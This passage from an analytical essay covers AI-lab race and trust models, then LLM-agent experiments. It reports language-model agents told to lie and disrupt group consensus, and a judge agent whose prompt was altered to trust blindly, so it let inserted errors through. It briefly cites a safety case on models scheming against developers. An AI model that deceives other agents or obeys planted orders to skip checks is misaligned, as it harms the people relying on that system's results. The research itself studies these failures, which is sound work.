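A small calculation shows how much this mistake matters. Suppose lab A thinks there is a 50% chance that lab B is cooperative, meaning that B would join a slowdown, and a 50% chance that B is out to win. B then buys an enormous number of chips. A lab that is out to win would certainly do this, but a cooperative lab that feared A might do it too, say with 80% probability. A should then lower its estimate that B is cooperative from 50% to 44%. But if A can't imagine that anyone fears it, it might think a cooperative lab would buy the chips with only 20% probability. Its estimate then falls to 17%, well below the 30% that the two-lab stag hunt requires. A speeds up, and B then has to judge whether A did so out of fear or to win.

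The mistake is not essential, though. If A reads every step correctly, four purchases of this kind still bring its estimate down to 29%.

Jervis thought that only some arms build-ups were misunderstandings. He contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and any concession encourages it. The same purchase of chips fits both models, but they imply opposite responses.

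Another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a cooperative state can show it is cooperative by making a gesture small enough for it to risk, but too risky for a state that hopes to exploit the other. His main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do this.

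A gesture meant to win trust can backfire if it lowers every lab's payoff by the same amount. In the stag hunt above, winning a rival's trust raises a cooperative lab's payoff from 3 to 10, a gain of 7. A lab that plans to race ahead of a trusting rival gains 9, because its payoff rises from 3 to 12. If the gesture lowers each lab's payoff by 8, only the lab that plans to race ahead will make it. Letting outsiders monitor the pace of training might avoid this problem, because monitoring barely burdens a lab that is really slowing down but ruins the plan of one that is secretly speeding up.

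The gesture can help even if it doesn't prove that B is cooperative. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is cooperative, and that cooperative labs make the gesture 90% of the time and exploiters 30% of the time. Seeing the gesture raises A's estimate to 43%, which is enough for A to cooperate in the two-lab stag hunt but not in one with four labs.

Kydd also concluded that a lasting conflict is some evidence that at least one side is uncooperative, and not merely distrusted, because cooperative states can reassure each other. He thought most of the mistrust in the early Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was untrustworthy. Likewise, if AI labs keep racing when they could easily reassure each other, an observer should suspect that at least one of them would rather win than cooperate. This inference depends on the labs having a way to reassure each other, and a lab may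 be unable to show its rivals what it is doing without also revealing its methods.

### Why a true warning may not be believed

The most useful thing one lab can tell another is often that a new kind of model is dangerous. Suppose the other lab starts with a 10% credence that the risk is high. It thinks that the sender would certainly issue a warning if the risk were high, and that the sender would issue one anyway, with probability q, if the risk were low. By Bayes' rule, its credence after a warning is

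0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q)

If q is 0.1, the listener's credence rises to 53%. If q is 0.5, it rises only to 18%, and if the listener thinks the sender would warn in any case, credence stays at 10%. A listener who needs a credence of at least 30% to act will act only if q is below about 0.26.

The formula does not include the sender's actual honesty. A lab that has conclusive evidence and has never exaggerated anything might still leave a rival at 18% because the rival believes that fear helps sell products. Since q also covers sincere mistakes, a lab with a reputation for nervousness has the same problem as one with a reputation for marketing. Much of the argument over Mythos was in effect about the value of q.

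Repeating a warning does not help if the same motive lies behind each repetition, but a warning from a second company does if its reasons are separate. If the listener puts q at 0.5 for each of two independent senders, hearing from both raises its credence to 31%. If both senders would profit from the same scare, the second warning may add almost nothing.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, considers the problems of credibility and racing together. In its model, two competing labs each have a private early-warning system, and each must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other. The race makes a warning look manipulative, because a lab would benefit if its rival became alarmed and slowed down.

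The model produces what its author calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in a state after the conditions that produced it have changed, as iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. In the model, the labs fear losing their position and set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to bring about joint safety action.

Suppose each lab would start the safety project once the risk of disaster reached 30% if it were sure the other would do the same, but would wait until 80% if it had to go alone. A warning then convinces both that the risk is 60%. If each expects the other to wait for 80%, neither starts, even though both believe the warning and would act on it if they were confident the other would too.

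The model also shows that a lab can damage trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning seem more severe. To estimate the possible damage with the warning formula, suppose a safety test always raises an alarm when the risk is high and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is low. If a lab runs the test once and reports an alarm, q is 0.1 and the rival's credence rises to 53%. Now suppose the rival suspects that the lab ran ten such tests and would report any alarm it got. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent tests is 65%, so the same report raises credence only to 15%. If the lab ran only one test but can't prove it, the rival will discount its report just as much.

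The author concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A lab that exaggerates to such a rival will soon be found out, so the rival can assume a lower q. But usually a rival can check a claim about the most advanced models only if it has nearly built one. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between companies whose progress is nearly equal, because each has more to gain by breaking a deal. The rivals with the most reason to believe a warning may therefore also be the most tempted to ignore it, unless someone else can check the evidence.

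The paper also assesses whether labs could game existing early-warning systems and proposes a simple procedure for scoring warnings. The procedure builds on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about AI models that might scheme against their developers.

### Racing without distrust

All of this assumes that labs would slow down together if they trusted each other. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. A player in a stag hunt would give that answer, but so could a lab that planned to exploit the pause.

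In some models, labs race even without distrust. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster does little to slow the race, even though nobody could dismiss it as marketing. The labs raise their estimate of the danger, but they are under as much pressure as before to deploy first because the winner takes nearly everything. In some cases the disaster speeds up the race. It slows the labs only if it is bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by making companies liable for harm.

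The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much faster labs race than they would under a common rule. In his model, three labs go through a takeoff period that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. The labs know all of this and predict each other's pace correctly.

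Gan calculates how large the benefit of one more month of delay must be before a lab accepts it. Let V be the amount by which that month reduces the total hazard. A common rule for all the labs would keep adding months until V fell to r, the monthly discount rate, because the only cost of waiting is that the rewards come later. The prize goes to one of the labs however long they all wait. A lab choosing for itself stops slowing down when

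V = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of labs, κ (kappa) measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. r is multiplied by N because when one of the three labs speeds up, it adds only a third as much hazard as when all three do, but it gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival. The last term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With Gan's figures, a month of delay must reduce the hazard by 0.25 percentage points under the common rule and by 8.3 points for a racing lab. The prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

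| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but the prize still rewards speed | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| The prize does not reward speed, but each lab still counts a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

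If Gan is right, trust alone achieves very little. Even if all three labs promised to follow the common rule, and each was certain that the other two would keep the promise, each would still gain by speeding up. This is because, at that pace, another month of delay is worth 0.25 points to the industry, while a lab acting for itself demands 8.3 before it will wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. One lab's restraint doesn't achieve much, since its rivals slow only part of the way. In the model, a rule that binds every lab works, and so would the ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research adds.

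The results in the table depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also reports results for a 25% chance of catastrophe. More importantly for trust, he assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then picks the value of κ that makes them choose to. If real labs spend that much partly because they distrust each other, this method would attribute the effect of distrust to the prize. The model therefore shows only that labs could race this fast without any distrust.

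The labs in Gan's model also choose their pace once and cannot change it later. None of them can offer to stay slow as long as the others do, or threaten to speed up if they don't, although trust usually works through such conditional promises.

### When labs can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their development speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at rate β (beta) with its rival's. "Racing" means developing at top speed, and "pacing" means staying level with the threshold,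 where there is no risk.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is so profitable for its risk that the firms cannot keep pacing together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from either one alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing is not.

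In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together from a tie at the threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.345, so both prefer to pace. But if its rival always races, a firm with a small lead does slightly worse by slowing down until the rival catches up (0.340) than by racing straight away (0.345).

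Trust therefore decides the outcome only in the middle range of hazard, where the game is essentially a stag hunt. At lower hazards, each firm does better by racing, whatever it believes about the other. At higher hazards, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The model can still produce a race at high hazards if safety is already far behind, because the leader then loses too much by waiting.

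The boundaries also mean that a warning can help if both firms believe it. If both firms put the effective hazard at 0.4, and evidence they both accept then raises their estimate to 0.9, pacing becomes possible where it was not before. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that such evidence would change little. The disagreement seems to depend on what the loser of the race is left with. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning profits as long as no disaster happens, so each has a reason to avoid one. A firm that would be ruined by losing the race has much less reason to do so.

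Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that both firms can see everything, and suppose that each firm's new models stay internal, hidden from its rival, for a time L. A firm that breaks the agreement by racing can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before the other finds out and starts racing too, so cheating becomes more profitable as L grows.

A constant hazard of 0.9 makes this easy to work out for the example above, with a discount rate of 3 as in the original. Keeping to the agreement is worth 0.40, and cheating is worth

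0.417 − 0.072·e^(−2.4L)

With almost no lag, cheating yields 0.345 and nobody would do it. Cheating and pacing yield the same amount when the lag, L, is about 0.61. If the hazard is 0.6 instead, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than about 0.09. The units of time are arbitrary, but in this comparison labs facing the milder danger need to see into each other's work about seven times sooner.

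When the lag is too long, a partner who suspects cheating is right. The lag causes the distrust, and persuading the partner to be more trusting would only make it easier to exploit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who can see a company's internal models, would shorten the lag. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so better information makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

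### A model with trust as a number

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, models trust directly. Each firm is either rational or a type that never stops developing, whatever happens, and does not know which type its rival is. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. A believable report from the rival could raise trust, but trust in this model does not mean belief in the rival's reports. A firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay.

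Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on firms that have reached the point where each would stop if it knew that the other was stopping. The formula from Askell and colleagues gives the amount of trust that a joint stop needs. In the paper's numerical example, the discount rate is 0.1. If this means 10% a year, racing leads to disaster after one year on average, and the payoffs in years of current profit are as follows when the average delay in detection is two years:

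- a = 10 if both firms stop now
- b = 0.74 if a firm stops and its rival never does
- c = 5.45 if a firm keeps going until it sees that its rival has stopped
- d = 1.18 if both race until disaster

The threshold level of trust is (1.18 − 0.74) / [(10 − 5.45) + (1.18 − 0.74)], or about 9%. It is low because a firm that stops alone loses little compared with what a joint stop would save. Below the threshold, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. Between 9% and about 17%, the firms may stop together at once or race until disaster. Above 17%, a firm benefits from stopping without waiting for the other, and as trust rises, two rational firms become less likely to race for ever. In this model, unlike Gan's, a modest increase in trust can prevent disaster.

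Faster detection lowers one of these thresholds and raises the other. If the average delay falls from 24 months to 15, the trust needed to stop first falls from 17% to 13%, because a rational rival will learn of the stop and follow sooner. But the trust needed for a joint stop rises from 9% to 11%. A firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped gets the proof sooner, so it loses less by waiting, and c rises from 5.45 to 6.43.

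Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose trust in each other is about 8%. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the firms can stop together. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, they can only race. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm benefits from stopping first.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no such trap, and faster disclosure never makes pacing harder in its model, probably because its firms can start racing again. A firm that delays its own slowdown risks setting off a race, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* a firm that has stopped can do nothing to a rival that carries on. Labs that don't trust each other much should therefore be wary of a permanent halt with slow or partial monitoring, and may do better with a slowdown that each can reverse if the other cheats.

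## Experiments in which language-model agents were made suspicious

The logs of failed coding agents did not show whether the agents had been suspicious or inattentive. In 2026, two teams published experiments in which they gave groups of agents the same task and made some groups more suspicious, usually by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. One team used a game about agreeing on a number, and the other used a stag hunt. In both experiments, the agents with more reason for suspicion did worse, but suspicion was not the only thing that differed between the groups.

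### A warning about liars who did not exist

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on one. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short justification, sees everyone else's proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group reaches valid consensus if all the honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent gains more from one number than from another, so conflicting interests can't explain a failure. If everyone is honest, a simple rule such as "take the lowest number proposed" would produce consensus in two rounds.

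The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, small models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. In 600 runs without a liar, they reached valid consensus 41.6% of the time. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

Some groups received a prompt saying that the network might contain malicious agents trying to prevent agreement, although it contained none. Groups of 14B agents given this warning reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long to agree. If Berdoz and colleagues divided their runs evenly, each percentage is based on about 150 runs, and a 16-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

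Berdoz and colleagues describe the comparison prompt as leaving out any mention of malicious agents, but the version in their appendix tells the agents that everyone is honest and adds "trust them!" The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and doesn't show how agents would have done with a prompt that mentioned neither malice nor trust. The warning prompt also lists stopping while honest agents still disagree as a way to lose, whereas the reassuring prompt mentions only running out of time. This difference could make agents given the warning slower to vote to stop, even if they suspected nobody.

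The agents' weak skills explain more of the failures than the warning does. Across both prompts, the 14B agents succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the 8B agents in 15.8%, a gap about three times as large as the gap between the two prompts. Even with the reassurance, a quarter of the 14B groups failed at a task that a one-line rule would solve.

### Why the groups stalled

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real liars to groups of eight honest 14B agents. The liars were also language-model agents, instructed to disrupt the game while appearing cooperative. A single liar made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped on an invalid result. Computer scientists call this failure to finish a loss of liveness.

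The rules make stalling a much easier way to fail. With one liar, six of the nine agents must vote to stop, so the game can end even if two honest agents don't. With four liars, eight of the twelve must vote to stop, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. An honest agent that sees a number different from the rest also can't tell whether it comes from a liar, which it can ignore, or from an honest agent that hasn't yet agreed.

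The liars had to send the same message to everyone, so all the agents could see any remaining disagreement, and the group could stop on a wrong result only if most of them missed it. The liars also had little reason to try for a wrong result, because their prompt counted a game that ran out of time as a win. A liar who wanted the group to choose a particular number might have behaved differently, but Berdoz and colleagues tested only one kind of liar. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, saw similar failures in a smaller Llama model and largely prevented them by having each honest agent ignore the most extreme proposals.

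### One word in a stag hunt

Unlike in the number game, an agent in a stag hunt takes a risk by going along with the others. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play with the payoffs from the last section: 10 points each if all hunt the stag, 3 for hunting a hare, and nothing for hunting the stag when anybody else does not. As before, an agent with three partners should hunt the stag only if it is at least 67% confident that each of them will too.

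Each of the four agents ran on a different model (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B or DeepSeek-V3). Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% when each agent could broadcast a single word before choosing. The word was "stag" in 73% of the messages from cooperative rounds, and vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

Groups of two pairs of related models cooperated 52.2% of the time even without messages, and every time with them. Related models may more easily predict what the others will do. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) similarly reports that copies of one model could often coordinate without messages in two-player games but were far less reliable in teams.

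Messages help less when the agents' interests conflict. Madmoun and Lahlou also used a public goods game, in which agents pay tokens into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally, and can afterwards spend tokens to punish each other. In the standard version, a contributor got back 0.4 of each token it put in. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 tokens to 128, because agents that announced their cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. In a second version, where contributors got back the whole token, all agents contributed everything when they could send messages.

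Madmoun and Lahlou write that GPT-4o and o1-preview, then among OpenAI's leading models, showed the same pattern as the agents that played the stag hunt. However, they tested these two models only in the second version of the public goods game.

### A liar among the hunters

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, reused this stag hunt over five rounds and replaced one or two of the agents with liars, which were fixed scripts that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted a hare. In a milder version, the script contradicted its broadcast only half the time. Each row of the table summarises 20 games.

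| Honest agents hunting the stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One liar who defects half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

The hunt needs all four players, so a group with a liar who always defects could not have caught a stag. The fall from 98% to 43% therefore did the group no harm. After the first round, the honest agents could see that the liar's word was worthless, and each one that switched to hares gained 3 points. Surprisingly, around 40% kept hunting the stag, so the agents were less suspicious than they should have been.

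The half-time liar is a better test of how much suspicion lowers scores. If the three honest agents had always hunted the stag, they would have caught it in half the rounds and averaged 5 points each. The liar also kept its word often enough to clear the 30% threshold for a single doubtful partner, provided the other two were certain to hunt the stag. But the honest agents stopped relying on each other too, and all four players hunted the stag together in only 12% of rounds. The honest agents averaged 2.37 points, less than the 3 they would have earned by always hunting hares. Their caution was understandable, since they could not know how often the liar would defect, but it more than halved what they could have earned.

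### Limits on what the agents could see

El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a liar in which they limited whose words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw the words of its two neighbours but not the word of the agent opposite. In a star, one agent at the hub saw every word, and the other three saw only the hub's. The researchers told some groups about the limit but did not tell others.

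| All four hunt the stag | Everyone sees every word | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told what they can see | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents not told | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The agents cooperated perfectly when they didn't know about the ring and almost never when they did. El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation failed because the agents started reasoning about what the hidden players might intend, not because of the missing words themselves.

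The first column casts doubt on this conclusion. The two versions differ by 30 points there even though no words were hidden from anybody, so something else in the prompts must matter. The appendix shows several differences. The silent prompt refers to "a group of players" without giving their number, and it leaves hidden players out of the record of earlier rounds. The prompt for the informed agents includes an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which an agent could take as a hint that it isn't.

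Stating the number of players in the prompt seems to reduce cooperation by itself. In the previous experiment's games without a liar, the prompt gave the number but didn't mention visibility, and all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. In the silent version with full visibility, all four did so in 100% of rounds. As far as the published prompts show, the only difference is that the silent version leaves out the number.

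El Mir and colleagues could hardly have told agents in the silent ring that there were four players, because the agents would have noticed that one player's word was missing. But an agent that isn't told the number of players has no reason to think that anyone is hidden. It thinks it has heard everybody say "stag", so its cooperation doesn't show that agents will trust a player they haven't heard from.

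These objections do not apply to one comparison. Informed agents cooperated in 70% of rounds when they could see everything and in 5% in the ring, and both groups knew the number of players. Agents evidently cooperate much less when they know they are missing some of the messages. It is less clear whether suspicion is the cause, because an agent in the ring has good reason to be cautious even if it doubts nobody's honesty. It has not heard from the player opposite, and it knows that this player has not heard from it. The ring therefore removes something close to common knowledge, which the broadcast creates. A cleaner experiment would tell every group the number of players, drop the question about safety, and vary only what the agents can see and what they know about it.

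El Mir and colleagues also put a liar into the star and told the agents about the limit. Honest agents hunted the stag 13% of the time when the liar was the hub and 28% of the time when the hub was honest. The researchers say that lies and restricted visibility multiply each other's effects. The result with a lying hub fits that claim, but the rate with an honest hub was no lower than the 24% they found in a star without a liar.

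### Which models kept cooperating

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. El Mir and colleagues call a model defection-prone if, in more than half its games with a liar, it never returned to the stag after the first betrayal, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. They ran the four-player game with three line-ups of models, then further games with groups of two to six. The table adds up their counts of games in which a model switched to hares for good.

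| Model | Three line-ups of four | Groups of two to six |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 45 of 45 | 68 of 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 of 34 | 40 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 44 | 0 of 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 13 | 2 of 62 |

Mixtral and DeepSeek gave up on the stag almost every time, while Llama and Qwen seldom did, although Qwen came close to the dividing line with one line-up, at 7 of 15 games. GPT-4o was defection-prone in every game of the first set but cooperation-persistent in the second, when it played in groups of five and six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed defection-prone, but went from always giving up on the stag to doing so in just over half its games. For these two models, the reaction to betrayal seems to depend on the other players as much as on the model itself.

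The label also covers two different kinds of behaviour. GPT-4o was suspicious of honest partners. In 12 of its 27 games in the first set, it hunted a hare in the opening round, before anyone had betrayed it. In one of these games, it wrote that the players' different capitalisations of "stag" "could indicate uncertainty or a lack of coordination." Mixtral, by contrast, gave up on the stag because it had seen a player say one thing and do another.

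In the main experiment, the defection-prone models earned 2.42 points a round and the persistent models earned 0.45. An agent that is fooled once and hunts hares for the other four rounds earns 2.4 points a round, so the defection-prone models did about as well as possible without foreseeing the lie. After four betrayals in a row, Qwen interpreted the players' repeated friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust. El Mir and colleagues worry that training models to be cooperative makes them easy to exploit, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't establish why the models differ.

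### Suspicion learned from experience

Past games can make agents pessimistic too. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play a series of short games in which defecting was mostly the better choice, and asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, to write a lesson after each. In one lesson, Claude described defecting from the first round as "the dominant strategy" in such games. With these lessons in their prompts, the agents then played ten rounds of the public goods game and averaged 154 tokens each. Agents that had played the same short games but received bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully" averaged 251, and agents with no earlier games averaged 212.

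Each agent receives 200 tokens over the ten rounds, and contributions can only add to the group's total. The agents given the gloomy lessons therefore lost more by punishing each other than they gained by contributing. Madmoun and Lahlou found what they call learned pessimism in 62% of these agents' written reasoning, compared with under 5% for the agents given bland advice.

This comparison comes closer than the others to changing only one thing, since the earlier games were the same. But the lessons recommended a strategy as well as describing other players unfavorably, so an agent could have followed the advice without forming any opinion of its partners.

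A long memory can have a similar effect. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds while varying how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, it fell from 92% with two rounds of history to 21% with eighty. When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated, much of the cooperation returned.

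After counting words in 378,000 pieces of the agents' reasoning, the researchers attribute the decline in cooperation mainly to a loss of forward-looking thought rather than to rising paranoia. Training one model on examples of forward-looking reasoning raised its cooperation in all four games. The evidence against suspicion as a cause is weaker than the evidence that foresight matters, because one of the paper's plots shows paranoid wording becoming more common as the history grew.

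Some agents fail to cooperate because they play badly. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in two-player games. When players couldn't exchange messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched its action after every round in 91.5% of cases. It did so even in a game where cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does, so mistrust can't have been the reason. Across all the models and games, messages cut the switching rate from 64% to 19% and raised payoffs. Some of the benefit of messages may therefore come from steadying erratic players rather than from building trust.

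### What newer models do

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x22B came out in 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the number game or the stag hunt with liars on the latest models. The tasks are also toy problems with only points at stake. The suspicion usually comes from a line in a prompt, which a model may treat as an instruction to act cautiously rather than as information about the other agents.

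*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), the closest test on more recent models, reports milder results. It uses a stag hunt played by groups drawn from seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In the main version, five agents play and the hunt succeeds if three of them choose the stag. The simulator secretly reverses some agents' choices, changing both the action taken and the public record. The prompt asks agents to consider whether they trust the others, but doesn't mention that anything is wrong.

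When the simulator reversed the choices of four of the five agents, the hunt succeeded in only 12% of rounds. It would have succeeded in 78% if every agent had done what it originally chose. So most of the drop in success came from the reversals, and the agents' willingness to cooperate fell much less. But needing three hunters out of five is more forgiving than needing all four, so the newer models may simply have had an easier game. The researchers also had no matching five-player games without reversals for comparison.

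Messages still help newer models cooperate, especially when everyone can read them. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that public messages raised average cooperation across six model families from 59% to 92%. With only private messages, the average was 70%, and Gemini's cooperation fell from 55.5% without messages to 31.5%. The paper attributes this to side deals and unenforceable promises. The result also fits the earlier point that private messages don't create common knowledge.

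### Reports judged by their source

In most of these games, the agents have to guess what others will do. Distrust of a report is easier to isolate, because researchers can keep the report the same and change only the sender named on it.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested how group labels affect whether 12 open-weight models adopt other participants' answers. Each model answered questions on science, logic and the lengths of lines after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. When the participants had no labels, the models switched to their answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the participants were labelled as members of the model's own group, and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. The largest drop, to 4.2%, came from arbitrary labels that put the model in Group Blue and the others in Group Green.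 When the others were labelled as human, the drop was not statistically significant.

Distrusting the other group was useful here because its answer was always wrong. To test how distrust affects true reports, Soffer and colleagues added one participant who gave the right answer. When this participant and the wrong majority both belonged to the model's own group, the right answer made almost no difference, and the model followed the majority 16.4% of the time. When the participant came from the other group, the right answer made the model more likely to follow the majority, which it did 21.4% of the time, apparently because of who gave the answer.

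Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The rate was then 8.0% with the correct outsider and 8.1% without one. Agents that reason at length may therefore be less prone to this bias, though companies often use cheaper models that answer at once. Unsupported labels about safety also had a strong effect on models that answered at once. These models followed the wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members were labeled "safety-aligned" and 6.2% of the time when they were labeled as not safety-aligned.

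Source labels can also determine which claim a model accepts when it has no other evidence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people and places, so neither claim was wrong. The models tended to favor government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. This ranking is reasonable, but simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse a model's preference.

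Models' judgements of opinions can be influenced in the same way. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on political and social topics. All four agreed less when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". The effect was strongest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. It scored its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the writer was "a person" and 0% when the writer was from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The model seems to have lowered the score because the opinion didn't fit the writer's nationality, rather than because it judged the writer to be lying.

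One possible remedy is to remove agents' names from their debates. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes this after finding that agents treat an answer differently depending on whether it carries their own name or another agent's. Anonymity would also remove labels of rank, which draw models towards an endorsed answer whether it is right or wrong, according to *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026). But agents could then no longer use a source's track record.

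Making agents warier of all other agents doesn't seem to make them more accurate. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied debates among five GPT-4o agents on questions where they disagreed. In 37% of cases, an agent changed its answer on a second try even without seeing what the others thought, so a changed answer during a debate is weak evidence that other agents influenced it. The researchers then tried an intervention that made agents less likely to adopt each other's answers, whether right or wrong, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

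## Experiments and failure logs in which agents believed too much or shared too little

The experiments in the last section mostly made agents suspicious and measured the resulting harm. Other researchers have planted false reports among agents to see whether any would question them, and often none did. Logs of failed systems also contain far more missing or faulty checks than cases of agents ignoring each other. In some teams the problem starts earlier, because the agents never combine what they know.

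### An agent under orders to believe

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well three existing multi-agent systems cope with deliberate faults. One of them, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables. A generator agent writes an answer with its reasoning, and a judge agent looks for mistakes and sends faulty answers back for correction. To create a fault called blind trust, the researchers inserted errors into the generator's reasoning and changed the judge's prompt, ordering it to trust the generator unconditionally and not to verify anything.

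They measured the damage with a robustness score:

robustness = (tasks the system still solves with the fault) / (tasks it solves without the fault)

With GPT-5, Table-Critic normally solved 348 of 400 questions, but under blind trust it solved only about 22 of those, a score of 6.32%. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it normally solved about 313 and under blind trust about 221 of those, a score of 70.61%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5's judge obeying the order to trust blindly and letting errors through, whereas DeepSeek-V3's judge often disregarded the order and had the answer corrected.

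The gap appeared in only one of the three systems. In MetaGPT, where agents write software in a fixed sequence, and in Camel, where two agents shop online together, blind trust cut the score to 0% with either model. When the researchers planted false statements in MetaGPT without ordering any agent to believe them, GPT-5 scored 45% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 23%, so the stronger model, GPT-5, is not more gullible in general.

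Because the prompt ordered the judge to approve, the experiment measures obedience at least as much as belief. GPT-5's judge may have noticed some of the errors and approved them anyway. The warnings about liars in the last section have a similar weakness, since agents may have shown distrust only because their prompts called for it.

### One liar in a group

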